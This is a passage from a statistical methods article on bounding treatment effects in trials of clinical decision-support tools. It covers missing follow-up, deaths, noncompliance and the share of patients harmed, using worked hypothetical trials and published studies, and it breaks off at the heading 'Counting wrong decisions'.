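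Suppose the harm is rarer, such as a serious bleed. With the advice hidden, 90 of the 9,000 observed patients bleed (1.0%). With it shown, 184 of 9,200 do (2.0%). Chance could hardly explain this doubling, but all 184 bleeds could have happened among the 200 extra patients, so the bounds run from −1.0 to +1.04 percentage points. The trial can't establish whether the tool increased bleeding, because the gap in follow-up is as large as the bleed rate, even though it is only 2 percentage points and many trial teams would consider that a success. A gap of 94 patients, less than 1 percentage point, would have been enough to bring the lower bound down to zero.

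To narrow the bounds, the team would have to reduce the difference in follow-up between the trial arms. A larger trial would not help, because the bounds depend on the percentages of patients followed up. For a harm that affects 1 patient in 100, the team should aim for a difference of a few patients per thousand.

The Oregon health insurance lottery of 2008 shows the same fragility in real data. The state randomly chose which low-income applicants could apply for Medicaid, the public insurance programme, and surveyed them a year later. About half responded, and the control group was 7% more likely to respond than the lottery winners. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) reports that, without correction, winning the lottery raised the share of people reporting good health or better by 3.9 percentage points. After standard trimming, the lower bound was −1.3 points, so the benefit was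 no longer certain. The lower bounds for the paper's three other yes-or-no measures of health, including depression, also fell below zero.

Larger gaps in observation rates between arms tend to widen the bounds. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, had to trim 29% of the control group in one task. It reports that the share of results reaching a cut-off of 20 was 15 points higher with the intervention, but the bounds ran from −10 to +31 points. These bounds also assume monotone observation, which the paper describes as less clear-cut for this task.

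### When the advice adds some patients and removes others

Monotone observation rules out any patient whom the trial would observe only if the software hid the advice, but such patients are easy to imagine. A tool that predicts kidney injury may lead clinicians to order more tests for high-risk patients and skip them for low-risk patients. A tool that recommends stopping antibiotics may result in some patients going home early, where ward staff can't observe them, and others returning for a review. If clinicians can withdraw from the trial, some may leave because the alerts annoy them, while others might leave if assigned to the control arm because they had hoped to get the tool.

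Deaths raise the same problem. Monotonicity here means that the advice never causes a death. Barnatchez, Butler and colleagues (2026) make this point about treatments generally in *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time*. Wang and colleagues doubt the assumption in trials of acute disease, because a trial is usually unethical if its researchers already believe that one arm improves survival. In contrast, *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* finds the assumption plausible for telecare because telecare aims to improve well-being.

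But the intention to help patients is weak evidence for the assumption. The kidney alerts in ELAIA-1 were also meant to help, yet deaths were more common with the alert at some hospitals and slightly less common at others. If both differences were real, the alert would have prevented some deaths and caused others, and the assumption would fail in both directions.

Dropping the assumption widens the bounds. In the trial with incomplete follow-up, 500 patients are unobserved when the advice is shown. So at most 500 of the 9,000 observed with the advice hidden would have gone missing had the software shown it. At least 8,500 patients per arm are therefore always-observed. In the extreme case, the strata are:

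| Stratum | If the advice only adds observations | If it removes as many as the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| Always-observed | 9,000 | 8,500 |
| Observed only with the advice shown | 500 | 1,000 |
| Observed only with the advice hidden | 0 | 500 |
| Never observed | 500 | 0 |

Both arms now need trimming, by 1,000 patients with the advice shown and by 500 with it hidden. The effect is largest if all 665 harms with the advice shown occurred in always-observed patients (665 / 8,500 = 7.82%) and 500 of the 540 harms with it hidden occurred in the trimmed patients, which leaves 40 (0.47%). The upper bound is therefore +7.35 points. The effect is smallest if none of the 665 harms with the advice shown occurred in always-observed patients and all 540 with it hidden did (6.35%), so the lower bound is −6.35 points.

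Zhang and Rubin derived these bounds without assuming monotonicity. Lee explains that they are informative only if the observation rates in the two arms add up to more than 100%. If 49% of outcomes were missing in one arm and 52% in the other, the observation rates would add up to only 99%, and there might be no always-observed patients.

A trial team may find both assumptions too extreme. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) offers a compromise, in which the analyst assumes that at least a chosen share of the patients observed in one arm would also be observed in the other. In one of its examples, a small departure from monotonicity made Lee's bounds exclude the true effect, which was zero. Allowing 5% of people to depart from it gave wider bounds that included zero. In the hypothetical trial, the compromise gives:

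| Share of patients observed with the advice hidden who could go missing if it is shown | Bounds on the effect among the always-observed |
|---|---|
| None | −4.17 to +1.39 points |
| At most 1% (90 patients) | −5.22 to +2.41 points |
| At most 2% (180 patients) | −6.12 to +3.46 points |
| No limit (at most 500 patients, or 5.6%) | −6.35 to +7.35 points |

Equal follow-up in the two arms does not guarantee that the same kinds of patients are observed in both. Suppose each arm has 10,000 patients, and the trial observes 9,000 of them and records 540 harms. If the advice can only cause patients to be observed, or only cause them to be missed, equal follow-up means that it changed nobody's observation, and the effect is zero. Without that assumption, the 1,000 patients missing from one arm may be quite different from the 1,000 missing from the other, and the bounds on the effect run from −6.75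 to +6.75 percentage points.

The data can sometimes disprove the assumption of monotone observation. The simplest check is whether the trial observes more patients in the arm where the assumption predicts more, but a trial can pass this check even when the assumption is false. In Rubin's made-up drug trial, survival rises from 40% to 60% with the drug even though the drug kills a fifth of the patients. Assuming monotone observation there gives bounds of −150 to 0 points, which exclude the true effect of +200.

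A stronger check compares observation rates within groups defined before randomisation. Suppose half the patients are at high risk, and showing the advice raises their observation rate from 85% to 97% but lowers the rate for the low-risk half from 95% to 93%. The overall rate rises from 90% to 95%, which fits the assumption, but the fall among low-risk patients contradicts it. If the two arms have equal observation rates, Lee suggests comparing the baseline traits of the observed patients, which should match if the assumption holds. Neither check can detect opposite changes among patients with the same recorded traits.

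Semenova ran the group comparison on Job Corps, the data for which Lee developed his method, and found that monotonicity fails there. In weeks 60 to 89 after the lottery, the programme reduced employment on average but significantly raised it in some groups, such as people who had recently received welfare payments. Lee's bounds for week 90 were narrow, from 4.2% to 4.3%, because the overall employment rates were almost equal in the two arms. When Semenova let the direction of the employment effect differ between groups but made no further use of background data, the bounds widened to about −3% to +11%. Her preferred estimate, 4.0% to 4.6%, used thousands of background variables and assumed that only a few of them mattered.

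### When patients die before the harm can happen

Suppose now that every unobserved patient in the hypothetical trial died in hospital, and that the harm outcome is readmission within 30 days of discharge. The same counts then give four comparisons:

| Outcome | Advice hidden | Advice shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.0% | 5.0% | −5.0 points |
| Left hospital alive and was readmitted | 5.4% | 6.65% | +1.25 points |
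| Either of these | 15.4% | 11.65% | −3.75 points |
| Readmitted, among patients who left alive | 6.0% | 7.0% | +1.0 point |

The first three rows compare all 10,000 patients in each arm, so randomisation makes those comparisons fair. The last row compares only survivors, who differ between the arms. The patients whom the tool saved are probably frailer than the rest, and their readmissions may account for the whole increase.

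The effect in the second row is valid but is a poor measure of safety, because patients who die cannot be readmitted. *Causal Inference for First Non‐Fatal Events With the Competing Risk of Death* explains that a treatment can change how often non-fatal events occur by acting on the events themselves or by changing who lives long enough to have one. A tool that increased deaths among frail patients could therefore lower the readmission rate.

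The third row is a composite outcome, which counts death as a harm. It applies to every patient and doesn't rely on monotonicity or a hidden stratum. Zehavi and Nevo (2021), in *A matching framework for truncation by death problems*, object that such a measure mixes the effect on survival with the effect on the other outcome. Here, it gives a death the same weight as a readmission. If another tool raised deaths by 1 percentage point and cut readmissions by 4, the composite would improve by 3 points even though the tool caused 100 more deaths per 10,000 patients. A trial team that uses a composite should also report deaths separately.

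Giving death its own score still requires a value judgement. Rubin considers a version of his drug trial in which the four groups are the same size and a dead patient's quality of life is scored as 0. The average effect is then (200 + 600 − 800 + 0) / 4 = 0, so the drug seems to do nothing, although it helps everyone who would survive either way and leaves the overall death rate unchanged. He objects that this scoring mixes facts with value judgements, since patients differ in how they would weigh a poor quality of life against death.

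The effect among always-survivors requires no such weighing. If the advice never causes a death, the trimming bounds apply unchanged, and the advice changes readmission in this group by between −4.17 and +1.39 points. But Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, note that always-survivors are often healthier than other patients. As with compliers, nobody can identify them individually, so a recommendation based on them could harm patients outside the group.

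The group of always-survivors also changes over time. Fewer patients would survive to day 90 in both arms than to day 30, so the estimated effect may change only because the group has changed. Barnatchez and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how always-survivors differ from all enrolled patients at each time point. The simplest comparison is easy if the advice never causes a death, because every survivor in the arm with hidden advice is then an always-survivor. The trial team can compare these survivors' average age or kidney function with that of all patients at enrolment.

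Other approaches try to keep every patient in the analysis. One is to count harms for as long as each patient lives. Suppose a patient would live 6 months without the tool and 12 months with it, and would fall once every 6 months either way. The tool then doubles his falls from one to two only because he lives longer.

For a patient who would live 6 months without the tool and 12 months with it, Zhao and colleagues propose splitting follow-up in two. He would be alive in either arm for the first 6 months, so the tool's effect on falls can be assessed fairly over that period, and in this example it is zero. A separate summary describes the 6 extra months he would live only with the tool. Every patient contributes to the first comparison for as long as he would survive in both arms. However, nobody can observe both survival times for the same patient, so estimating this effect requires further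 assumptions and a baseline variable that predicts survival but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Such a variable would be hard to find in a hospital trial, where most things that predict death also predict other harms.

An analyst could instead ask what would have happened if nobody had died. *The estimands framework*, a primer on the ICH guidance, warns that there is usually no way to specify how the patients would have avoided death.

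Zhao and colleagues also develop separable effects, which divide a treatment into a part that affects survival and a part that affects the other outcome. A future trial with four arms could test the two parts separately. This approach might suit a tool that gives two distinct recommendations, such as one on antibiotics and one on physiotherapy after discharge. A single recommendation to stop an antibiotic is hard to divide because it may affect both the patient's survival and his return to hospital.

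## What if both following and observation depend on the tool?

In many trials, clinicians follow the tool's advice in only some cases, and the advice also changes which patients' outcomes the researchers can observe. These problems are often linked, for example when only clinicians who accept a recommendation book the review visit that goes with it. Dividing by the complier share assumes that every outcome is known, and trimming does not account for who followed the advice, so neither method is enough on its own.

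### Sixteen kinds of case

Every case belongs to one of four strata for agreement and one of four for observation, which makes 16 joint strata. Three assumptions can rule some of them out:

| | Always observed | Observed only if advice is shown | Observed only if advice is hidden | Never observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Yes | Yes | No (monotone observation) | Yes |
| Never-taker | Yes | No (exclusion) | No (monotone observation) | Yes |
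| Always-taker | Yes | No (exclusion) | No (monotone observation) | Yes |
| Defier | No (monotone agreement) | No (monotone agreement) | No (monotone agreement) | No (monotone agreement) |

Assuming monotonicity in both following and observation leaves nine strata. The exclusion restriction removes two of these if it also covers observation. Showing the advice can then change whether the trial records a patient's outcome only by changing whether the clinician follows the tool. If clinicians in the control arm cannot open the tool, there are also no always-takers, and five strata remain.

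Only the always-observed compliers let us compare following the tool with not following it. Never-takers and always-takers each show only one kind of decision, and compliers whose outcomes are recorded in only one arm have no outcomes to compare with in the other. The target is therefore the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among cases with D(1) = 1, D(0) = 0 and S(1) = S(0) = 1. Blanco, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Bounds on Average and Quantile Treatment Effects on Duration Outcomes*, give the same reason for studying only this kind of stratum, and add that studying effects in the others would require further and probably stronger assumptions. Imai (2007), in *Identification Analysis for Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance and "Truncation-by-Death"*, was among the first to derive sharp bounds for compliers when some outcomes do not exist.

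### An example with both problems

A third hypothetical trial has 10,000 patients per arm, and clinicians in the control arm cannot open the tool. Following the tool means opening its advice and acting on it, so D is 0 for every control case. Compliers therefore include some cases in which the clinician would have taken the recommended action anyway, which probably dilutes the effect. As before, the example excludes sampling error.

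| Arm | Clinician's response | Patients | Outcomes observed | Harms observed | Harm rate among the observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown | Follows it | 4,000 | 3,800 | 304 | 8.0% |
| Advice shown | Ignores it | 6,000 | 5,400 | 270 | 5.0% |
| Advice shown | All | 10,000 | 9,200 | 574 | 6.2% |
| Advice hidden | No access | 10,000 | 8,900 | 480 | 5.4% |

An analyst might apply the LATE formula to the observed patients. Their harm rates differ by 0.85 percentage points between the arms. Clinicians followed the tool for 3,800 of the 9,200 observed patients in one arm (41.3%) and for none in the other. Dividing 0.85 by 0.413 gives an effect of +2.05 percentage points.

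That figure is not the effect in any fixed group of patients. The LATE formula works because never-takers make up the same share of both arms and cancel out. Among observed patients, they make up 58.7% of one arm (5,400 of 9,200) and 60.7% of the other (5,400 of 8,900), so they don't cancel. The observed followers may also include patients who were observed only because the clinician followed the advice, and these patients have no counterparts in the control sample.

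### Subtract, then trim

The way round this is to isolate the compliers in the control arm before comparing anything. With no access in that arm, every case in which the clinician ignores displayed advice is a never-taker, and random assignment puts about 6,000 such cases in the control arm too. By the exclusion restriction, advice that the clinician ignores changes neither the patient's harm nor his follow-up. The never-takers in the control arm should therefore also have 5,400 observed outcomes and 270 harms. Subtracting them from the control totals leaves:

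- 8,900 − 5,400 = 3,500 observed compliers
- 480 − 270 = 210 harms among them, a rate of 6.0%

The followers in the other arm had a harm rate of 8.0%, so the naive contrast among compliers is +2.0 points. But this contrast compares 3,800 observed patients in one arm with 3,500 in the other.

The next step needs monotone observation, here the assumption that following the advice never causes a patient to go missing. All 3,500 observed compliers in the control arm are then always-observed, and 300 of the 3,800 in the other arm are extra. The full set of strata is:

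| Stratum | Patients per arm |
|---|---|
| Compliers, always observed | 3,500 |
| Compliers, observed only with the advice shown | 300 |
| Compliers, never observed | 200 |
| Never-takers, always observed | 5,400 |
| Never-takers, never observed | 600 |

The analyst then trims 300 followers in the two most extreme ways:

- If none of the 300 came to harm, the always-observed compliers had all 304 harms. Their rate is 304 / 3,500 = 8.69%, and the effect is +2.69 points.
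- If all 300 came to harm, the always-observed compliers had only 4 harms. Their rate is 4 / 3,500 = 0.11%, and the effect is −5.89 points.

The effect among always-observed compliers is therefore between −5.89 and +2.69 points. It would be zero if 94 of the 300 extra patients (31%) had come to harm. If 120 had, following the advice would have lowered harm by 0.7 points, but the analyst's ratio would still have been +2.05.

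The bounds are wide because the whole difference in follow-up occurs among compliers. The share of patients observed rises by only 3 percentage points between the arms overall, from 89% to 92%, but by 7.5 points among compliers, from 87.5% to 95%. This increase is itself a finding, and estimating it requires no trimming. If the missing patients had died, the tool would have prevented 300 deaths among 4,000 compliers.

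If clinicians in the control arm can agree with the tool, the analyst must also subtract the always-takers' observed outcomes and harms from those of the agreeing cases in the intervention arm before trimming.

### Checking the answer from the whole trial

Another way to derive the same bounds starts by trimming the whole arm. Under monotone observation, all 8,900 observed control patients are always-observed. Showing the advice produced 94 extra recorded harms (574 − 480) and 300 extra observed patients, so the effect of showing it is between (94 − 300) / 8,900 = −2.31 points and 94 / 8,900 = +1.06 points.

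Under the exclusion restriction, all of this effect comes from the 3,500 compliers, who make up 39.3% of the 8,900 always-observed patients. Dividing both figures by 0.393 gives +2.69 and −5.89 again. The correct divisor is the compliers' share of always-observed patients, not their share of all patients (40%) or the share of observed patients whose clinicians followed the tool (41.3%).

The two routes agree here only because the followers had at least 300 harms, so subtracting first is safer. If the followers had 250 harms and everything else were unchanged, at most 250 of the extra patients could have come to harm, and subtracting first would give a lower bound of −6.0 points. Trimming the whole arm ignores this limit and allows the other 50 harms to come from never-takers, which gives a scaled lower bound of −7.43 points.

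### If an assumption fails

Following the tool might also leave some patients' outcomes unrecorded, for example because they are sent home early. In the arm with advice, 200 of the 4,000 followers have no recorded outcome. So at most 200 of the 3,500 compliers observed in the control arm could be patients whose outcomes would have gone unrecorded if the clinician had followed the advice.

| Compliers who go missing because the clinician follows the advice | Always-observed compliers (at least) | Bounds |
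|---|---|---|
| None | 3,500 | −5.89 to +2.69 points |
| At most 100 | 3,400 | −6.18 to +5.71 points |
| At most 200 (the most the data allow) | 3,300 | −6.36 to +8.91 points |

The upper bound in the last row comes from assuming that the 3,300 had all 304 harms with the advice and only 10 of the 210 without it. The lower bound comes from assuming that they had none of the 304 with the advice and all 210 without it. The 600 unobserved never-takers in each arm do not affect either bound because, under the exclusion restriction, the advice changed nobody's follow-up in that group.

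That restriction now covers both harm and follow-up. If seeing advice and rejecting it raised harm by 1 point among the 5,400 observed never-takers, both bounds would fall by about 1.5 points. Possebom (2019), in *Sharp Bounds for the Marginal Treatment Effect with Sample Selection*, warns that the follow-up part may be a strong assumption in trials with drop-out, because assignment itself can affect people's willingness to stay in touch with the researchers.

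Suppose that clinicians who reject the advice order extra check-ups, that the trial observes 100 of the 5,400 never-takers only because of these check-ups, and that 50 of those 100 came to harm. The control arm then has 5,300 observed never-takers with 220 harms, which leaves 3,600 observed compliers with 260 harms. Only 200 followers need trimming, and the bounds become −4.33 to +1.22 points. These lie within the original bounds of −5.89 to +2.69, which hold however the 300 extra patients divide between followers and ignorers, as long as the advice only adds observations.

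### Outcomes lost after the decision

In the hypothetical trial, the software logs every clinician's response, and outcomes go missing later. The standard application with this structure is Job Corps, the training programme that Lee studied. He bounded the effect of winning the lottery for a place, rather than the effect of enrolling. Blanco and colleagues report that about 74% of the programme group and 4.7% of the control group had enrolled within four years.

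Chen and Flores (2015), in *Bounds on Treatment Effects in the Presence of Sample Selection and Noncompliance*, accounted for non-enrolment and missing wages together. They estimated that training raised the wages of "always-employed compliers" by 5.7% to 13.9% four years after the lottery, and by 7.7% to 17.5% when they left out Hispanic participants. These effects are larger than estimates that ignore non-adherence, as expected, because a quarter of the winners never enrolled.

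The bounds exclude zero because of two assumptions. Monotone observation means that training never keeps a complier out of a job they would otherwise have. Mean dominance means that compliers who would have a job with or without training would earn at least as much on average after training as compliers who have a job only because of it. Trimming alone gives the upper bound, and mean dominance raises the lower bound by ruling out the case in which those employed only because of training are the best paid.

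Frumento, Mealli and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating the Effect of Training on Wages in the Presence of Noncompliance*, give reasons to doubt both assumptions. They fitted a statistical model to the same experiment, with a separate wage distribution for each joint stratum. The data did not support monotone employment in any of the three periods. They suggest that some trained people refused jobs they would otherwise have taken. In their estimates, always-employed compliers also earned less than compliers who would have a job in only one arm, which is the reverse of what mean dominance assumes.

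Frumento and colleagues also calculated the naive ratio, dividing the wage difference between employed people in the two arms by the share of compliers:

| Weeks after the lottery | Naive ratio among the employed | Model estimate for always-employed compliers |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | $0.43 an hour | $0.28 an hour |
| 130 | $0.48 an hour | $0.25 an hour |
| 208 | $0.34 an hour | $0.29 an hour |

The naive ratio was higher every time. The model's figures correspond to wage increases of about 4% to 5%, slightly below Chen and Flores's lower bound of 5.7%. The figures and the bound are not strictly comparable, because Frumento and colleagues counted as compliers only people who would enrol within about six months, and their point estimates assume that log wages are normally distributed within each stratum. A positive effect on wages still seems likely, but the exact lower bound looks fragile.

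In the hypothetical trial, the conclusion would depend on which version of an assumption like mean dominance we made. If the 300 extra patients came to harm at least as often as the always-observed compliers, the effect would be between −5.89 and +2.0 points. If they came to harm no more often than those compliers, it would be between +2.0 and +2.69 points, and the trial would show that following the tool causes harm. The first version is more believable for a tool that prompts check-ups, because sicker patients have more reason to come back.

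### Decisions that exist only for some patients

Sometimes the problem comes earlier, because the clinician's decision exists only for some patients. Kennedy, Harris and Keele (2017), in *Survivor-complier effects in the presence of selection on treatment*, studied 13,011 deteriorating patients on general wards in 48 British hospitals, all assessed for possible transfer to intensive care. They asked whether transfer within four hours, rather than later, reduced deaths within 28 days. Patients who were never admitted to intensive care had no waiting time to measure.

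In place of a randomised assignment, they used the number of free beds at the time of the assessment. They argue that this was close to random because it was largely unrelated to how ill the patients were. Free beds affected both who was admitted and how fast (the middle row follows by subtraction):

| Outcome of the assessment | Fewer beds free than average | More beds free than average |
|---|---|---|
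| Admitted within four hours | 34% | 42% |
| Admitted later | 19% | 19% |
| Not admitted | 47% | 39% |

Waiting times are undefined for patients who are not admitted, so there are nine strata instead of 16, and monotonicity reduces them to six. The target group is the "survivor-compliers", patients whom intensive care would admit whether or not more beds were free, but would admit within four hours only if more were free.

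Even before anyone looks at deaths, the share of survivor-compliers could be anywhere from 0% to 8%. Prompt transfers rose by 8 percentage points. If all 8 points were patients who would not otherwise have been admitted, nobody's wait changed and the share is 0%. If instead 8% of patients moved from a late transfer to a prompt one, while another 8% gained admission and waited more than four hours, the share is 8%.

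Among patients whom intensive care would always admit, having more free beds changed mortality by between −19 and +6 points. Kennedy and colleagues had to divide this effect by a share that might be zero to get the effect of a prompt transfer, and the resulting bounds of −100 to +100 points ruled out nothing. Adding patients' age, illness severity and other background data narrowed the share to between 1% and 7% and the effect of free beds to between −14 and +5 points, but the bounds on the effect of a prompt transfer stayed at −100 to +100. Even if the share were known to be 7%, those bounds would run from −100 to about +38.

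Kennedy and colleagues therefore added a sensitivity analysis. They calculated the effect of prompt transfer across a grid of values, all within the estimated bounds, for the share of survivor-compliers and the effect of free beds. Most pairs of values implied that prompt transfer reduces deaths, but some implied that it increases them. Kennedy and colleagues regard this result, together with an earlier analysis in which intensive care generally lowered mortality, as some evidence for faster transfers. It is weak evidence, since most of the grid favours prompt transfer because the range from −14 to +5 lies mostly below zero, and nothing in the data makes one point on the grid more probable than another.

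Their method gives much narrower bounds when the tool or other instrument changes many decisions. In their simulations, the bounds had the maximum width of 200 points whenever survivor-compliers made up about 40% of patients or fewer. With a share of 65% and a true effect of 10 points, the bounds were 4 to 26. The 40% threshold is not general, because the simulations divided the remaining patients equally among the other five strata. At a share of 40%, the instrument therefore also brought another 24% of patients into the sample, compared with only 3% in the hypothetical trial of decision support.

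Kennedy and colleagues' formulas would give the same bounds for that trial if the software had kept the clinician's response only for patients with a recorded outcome. The 300 extra patients could then be followers, ignorers or a mixture, and the share of always-observed compliers would be between 35% and 38% instead of exactly 35%. The bounds on the effect would still be −5.89 to +2.69 points, because both extremes occur when the share is 35%. The intensive care study failed because its lowest possible share was zero rather than 35%.

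### Which method suits which trial

Chen and Flores's approach suits a trial in which the tool advises on every enrolled patient, the log records each clinician's response, and some outcomes later go missing. A typical example is a trial of a tool that recommends stopping antibiotics, where the harm is readmission. Some patients die before discharge and others do not return for follow-up, but the trial team still knows whether the clinician followed the advice for each of them.

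Kennedy and colleagues' approach is needed when showing the advice changes whether the decision arises. Suppose a tool recommends one of two antibiotics, and the researchers want to know whether the recommended drug is safer than the other. If showing the recommendation also leads clinicians to give some patients no antibiotic, those patients receive neither of the drugs being compared. Patients who die before the decision is due also receive neither. A language-model assistant could create the same problem if its recommendation depends on the clinician's notes and she writes enough of them only when she expects advice.

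A trial team can sometimes avoid the second situation by defining the decision more broadly. For example, "the patient received the recommended antibiotic" is either true or false for everyone, including patients who received no antibiotic. But the effect of the recommended drug is then measured against a mixture of the other drug and no drug, which may not be the comparison a prescriber wants.

The trial team should choose between the methods based on the order of events, which it can write down before the first patient enrols, and not on the size of their bounds. If the decision is undefined for some patients, coding it as "not followed" produces a definite complier share, but that precision comes from the coding.

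### More general methods

Researchers used to derive bounds separately for each combination of assumptions. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (Chen, Cui and Yang, 2024) replaces these derivations with one procedure based on linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of patients with each combination of potential outcomes and potential survival. The constraints are that the shares cannot be negative, must add up to 100% and must reproduce the observed data. An analyst can add monotonicity or a dominance assumption as another constraint and see how much the bounds narrow.

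Their framework also covers patients outside the always-observed stratum, including the "protected", who have an outcome only with the treatment. In the hypothetical trial, these would be the 300 extra compliers. Anywhere from none to all of them could have come to harm with the advice, and their outcomes without it are unobserved, so the bounds on the effect for them are −100 to +100 points.

The framework does not bound the effect among always-observed compliers, despite its name. Chen, Cui and Yang treat lost outcomes and non-adherence as separate problems, the first in the main text and the second in an appendix. Their bounds under monotonicity for always-observed patients as a whole agree with those of Kennedy and colleagues. An analyst with both problems must still add the second classification to the list of unknowns, or subtract and trim as above.

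*Analysis of Broken Randomized Experiments by Principal Stratification* (2024) goes further by allowing for both truncation by death and missing data. It targets compliers who are also always-survivors. It offers an estimator rather than bounds, so its result depends on stronger assumptions than those in the example.

Each further complication multiplies the number of strata. Blanco and colleagues studied how long Job Corps participants kept their last job, but some of those jobs were still continuing when the study ended. Standard assumptions reduced the resulting 36 strata to 15. Under their preferred assumptions, training lengthened the job by between 5.8% and 73.3% in the one stratum they could study, but the confidence interval included zero. That stratum may have been as small as 21% of the sample. A decision-support trial that measures time to harm would face the same difficulty if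 some patients were still unharmed when it ended.

Following can also be a matter of degree, as when a clinician makes half the recommended dose reduction. Lee and Liu (2025), in *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection*, extend trimming to treatments with many levels. They assume that there is one level at which everyone observed is always-observed, meaning they would be observed at every other level too. The share of always-observed people is then the lowest observation rate at any level. Suppose a trial randomised patients to four versions of an alert, from a faint icon to a full-screen warning, and observed 92%, 91%, 90% and 89% of them, respectively. The always-observed share would be 89%, and the analyst would trim the first three groups to that share.

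Lee and Liu estimate that increasing Job Corps training from about a week and a half to nine months raised the weekly earnings of always-employed people by at least 25%. Nobody randomised how long participants stayed, so the estimate relies on the assumption that people with the same recorded background stayed for different lengths of time for reasons unrelated to their earnings. For decision support, the equivalent assumption is that clinicians who follow the advice halfway treat the same kinds of patients as clinicians who follow it fully, once the analyst has adjusted for the records. Clinicians often depart from advice because of something not in the records, so the method is better suited to comparing randomised versions of an alert than degrees of following.

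Possebom keeps assignment as the source of chance variation and asks how the effect changes with people's willingness to take the treatment. Among non-Hispanic participants who would always be employed, training raised hourly wages by $0.33 to $0.99 for those who took it and would have raised them by $0.71 to $3.00 for those who did not. These ranges overlap, and they depend on assuming mean dominance, because the bounds under monotonicity alone were uninformative. If the pattern is real, those who would gain most from training were the least likely to take it.

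## Can a small average effect hide patients who were harmed?

In the main example, the rise in harm from 6.2% to 6.8% is a net figure. Showing clinicians the advice may have caused harm to 60 patients in every 10,000 and prevented it in none, or it may have caused harm to 160 and prevented it in 100. The trial's harm rates would be the same in both cases.

Every patient belongs to one of four groups. These are principal strata again, this time defined by the patient's outcome with the advice shown and with it hidden. The last two columns give the two most extreme ways of dividing 10,000 patients that fit the trial's harm rates:

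| Group | Advice shown | Advice hidden | Fewest harmed by the tool | Most harmed by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed by the tool | Harm | No harm | 60 | 680 |
| Saved by the tool | No harm | Harm | 0 | 620 |
| Harmed either way | Harm | Harm | 620 | 0 |
| Unharmed either way | No harm | No harm | 9,320 | 8,700 |

No trial can count the patients in the first row. A patient who is harmed when the advice is shown could belong to the first row or the third, and telling which would require knowing the same patient's outcome without the advice. That outcome is never observed, so enrolling more patients does not help.

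The harm rates still limit the size of the group. Patients who come to harm with the advice shown are in the first or third row, and those who come to harm with it hidden are in the second or third. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels the third row:

Share harmed by the tool − share saved by the tool = 6.8% − 6.2% = 0.6%

The share saved cannot be negative, so the share harmed is at least 0.6%. It is at most 6.8%, because everyone in the first row comes to harm with the advice shown. (It also cannot exceed the share who would be well with the advice hidden, but that is 93.8% here and matters only when harm is very common.)

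In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) calls the share of patients harmed the "fraction negatively affected" and proves that the bounds on it are sharp. Data can identify this fraction exactly only when, for each type of patient, one of the two options always leads to the same outcome. If patients are divided equally among those who are helped, those who are harmed, those who do well under either option and those who do badly under either, the average effect is zero even though a quarter of patients are harmed.

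Calculating the bounds within groups of patients and averaging them can narrow the range, but when harm is rare this mostly raises the lower bound. Suppose harm rises from 10.0% to 12.0% in the frailer half of the patients and falls from 2.4% to 1.6% in the rest. The tool must then have harmed at least 2% of the frailer half, or 1.0% of all patients, but the upper bound is still 6.8%.

### What the compliers add

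With an upper bound of 6.8%, the tool could have caused every harm in the arm that saw its advice, including harms to patients whose care it never changed. The exclusion restriction rules this out. It implies that always-takers and never-takers would have the same outcome in either arm, so they cannot be in the first two rows.

That leaves the compliers, who are 20% of patients and have harm rates of 9% with the advice shown and 6% with it hidden. By the same reasoning as before, the tool harmed between 3% and 9% of them. Multiplying by 0.2 gives between 0.6% and 1.8% of all patients. Stratifying by agreement cuts the upper bound by almost three quarters, even though the strata were defined without reference to harm.

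This calculation needs a stricter exclusion restriction than the LATE does. The LATE would still be 3 points if the tool's direct effects on the other patients averaged zero. If false reassurance harmed 50 always-takers in every 10,000 patients while better notes saved 50 never-takers, the LATE would not change, but the tool would have harmed another 0.5% of patients. Defiers also change the range, which is 0.6% to 2.45% in the earlier scenario with 5% defiers and the same trial counts.

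The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude about a particular patient. In the advice arm, 380 patients came to harm after the clinician agreed with the tool. If both assumptions hold, the advice caused between 60 and 180 of those harms, or 16% to 47%. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) discusses a strict reading of American malpractice law. Under that reading, a provider is liable only if the patient would certainly have escaped harm otherwise, a standard these figures fall far short of.

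### Does the advice help where the decision matters?

Imai and colleagues use principal strata in a different way in their analysis of the Dane County bail trial. They sort cases by how the outcome would respond to each decision. If the outcome is a new crime, there are three kinds of case:

- **Safe:** the person would commit no new crime, whether released or detained.
- **Preventable:** the person would commit one only if released.
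- **Risky:** the person would commit one either way.

They assume that detention would not cause anyone to offend. Useful advice should then make the official stricter in preventable cases and more lenient in safe ones. In risky cases, the better decision depends on the drawbacks of detention.

With random assignment, the exclusion restriction and this assumption, we can identify only the direction of the effect within each group. The decision changes the outcome only in preventable cases, so if showing the scores reduces crime, it must, on balance, have made the official stricter in those cases. The size of the effect depends on how many preventable cases there are, which nobody can observe.

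The trial's early counts are consistent with a wide range of effects. New crimes followed in 28.0% of cases with the scores hidden and 27.3% with them shown. If we count cash bail as detention, preventable cases could make up 0.7% to 41% of the total, and showing the scores would then have raised the use of cash bail among them by 2 to 100 percentage points. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because the 0.7-point fall in new crimes has a sampling error of about 4 points either way.

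Imai and colleagues get single estimates by also assuming that the records contain everything that influenced both the official's decision and the person's later behaviour. They doubt this assumption, because lawyers sometimes told the court about a person's job or family, so they test how sensitive the results are to it. Their estimates suggest that the scores made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men in the risky group. This would widen an existing gap between the sexes, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

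Their classification is appealing for evaluating clinical advice because it is based on whether the tool changes decisions for the patients who stand to gain. But the assumption that only one decision can cause the outcome is harder to defend in medicine. For example, a patient could die of a relapse if an antibiotic is stopped or of a drug reaction if it is continued. The assumption is more plausible for a narrow outcome, such as relapse of the original infection, but measuring only that outcome would miss some of the harm.

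### Counting wrong decisions

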